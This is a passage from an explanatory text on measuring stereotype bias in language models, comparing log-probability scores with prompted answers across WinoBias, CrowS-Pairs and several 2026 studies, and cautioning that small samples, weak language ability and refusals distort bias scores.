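A score near 50% doesn't show that a model is unbiased, because a model that can't process the sentences properly would also score about 50%. On 93 pairs about identity and demographics, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 75.3% of cases in Indonesian and 43.0% in Makasar, a much smaller language. The stereotypes were the same in both languages, so the lower score may reflect poor ability in Makasar rather than less bias. *AmchiBias* (2026), a benchmark about groups in Goa, checks for this problem by comparing each stereotyped sentence with a meaningless one. If a model can't reliably prefer the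 meaningful sentence, its results are not useful evidence about bias.

With 93 pairs, the margin of error is also about 10 percentage points either way. In Indonesian, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.5% on these pairs, lower than the base version, but OLMo 3 7B rose from 50.5% to 59.1% after tuning. Neither change alone is strong evidence of how tuning affects stereotypes.

### Stereotyped probabilities and stereotyped answers

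*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared log-probability comparison and prompted judgment on the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was late". The pronoun could refer to either person in half of the sentences and to only one in the other half. The log-probability method compares the probabilities the model gives the two occupations as the answer to whom the pronoun refers to. In the prompted method, the model writes its answer to a multiple-choice question.

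They measured bias the same way both times. If a model chooses the mechanic in 80% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", its bias for that occupation is 30 points. The table shows the average size of this difference over all 40 occupations for two of their four instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Sentences | Log-probabilities | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Ambiguous | 38.4 | 17.1 |
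| Llama 3 70B | Unambiguous | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Falcon 40B | Ambiguous | 39.7 | 45.4 |
| Falcon 40B | Unambiguous | 19.2 | 11.0 |

The biases of individual occupations correlated at 0.94 or more between the two readings in every model, and an occupation that leaned male under one reading also leaned male under the other. But the amount of bias differed. In ambiguous sentences, prompting more than halved it in Llama and raised it somewhat in Falcon, so a tester couldn't have predicted the amount under one reading from the amount under the other.

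The correlation is far higher than those for grammatical pairs, partly because both readings test who the model takes the pronoun to refer to, and each occupation's bias is averaged over many sentences, which removes much of the noise in single answers. In a second test on question answering, Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Their results show that the two readings can agree closely when they pose the same problem, but not that a CrowS-Pairs score predicts what a model will answer.

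Prompts about bias pairs often test whether a model can recognise a stereotype, rather than whether it prefers one. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) shows models both sentences of a CrowS-Pairs item and asks whether the first is more stereotypical than the second. In one setting, Qwen3.5 9B answered "yes" to essentially every item, whichever sentence came first. With its thinking switched off, it identified the stereotyped sentence in 35.3% of cases when that sentence came first and 93.9% when it came second, an average of 64.6%. The paper treats this average as a preference for stereotypes, but a model could score 100% by recognising stereotypes without ever endorsing one.

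Other prompts do require the model to choose, but it can refuse, which is impossible in a log-probability comparison. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) leaves refusals out of the bias score and counts them separately. Its forced-choice tasks asked models to choose between options labelled with different identities. Most models complied, and 98.7% of the scored answers followed the stereotype. A model that refused 95 of 100 such questions and gave stereotyped answers to the other five would score 100%, so the score should be reported with the refusal rate. The same model might well show no preference in a log-probability comparison.

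Two measures of bias can disagree even when both use a model's written output. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested stereotypes from Nepal and found that a model's agreement with a stereotype when asked was only weakly, and often negatively, related to its tendency to complete a text in line with that stereotype.

An evaluator should therefore report a probability preference for stereotyped sentences separately from a stereotyped answer to a question, because neither establishes the other. The probability preference is relevant when a model continues or ranks text, or when a researcher wants to know what the model learned from its training data. It doesn't show that a chat assistant will repeat the stereotype to a user. To learn how a model will treat job applicants, the evaluator has to give it applications that differ only in the applicant's group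 and compare its decisions.
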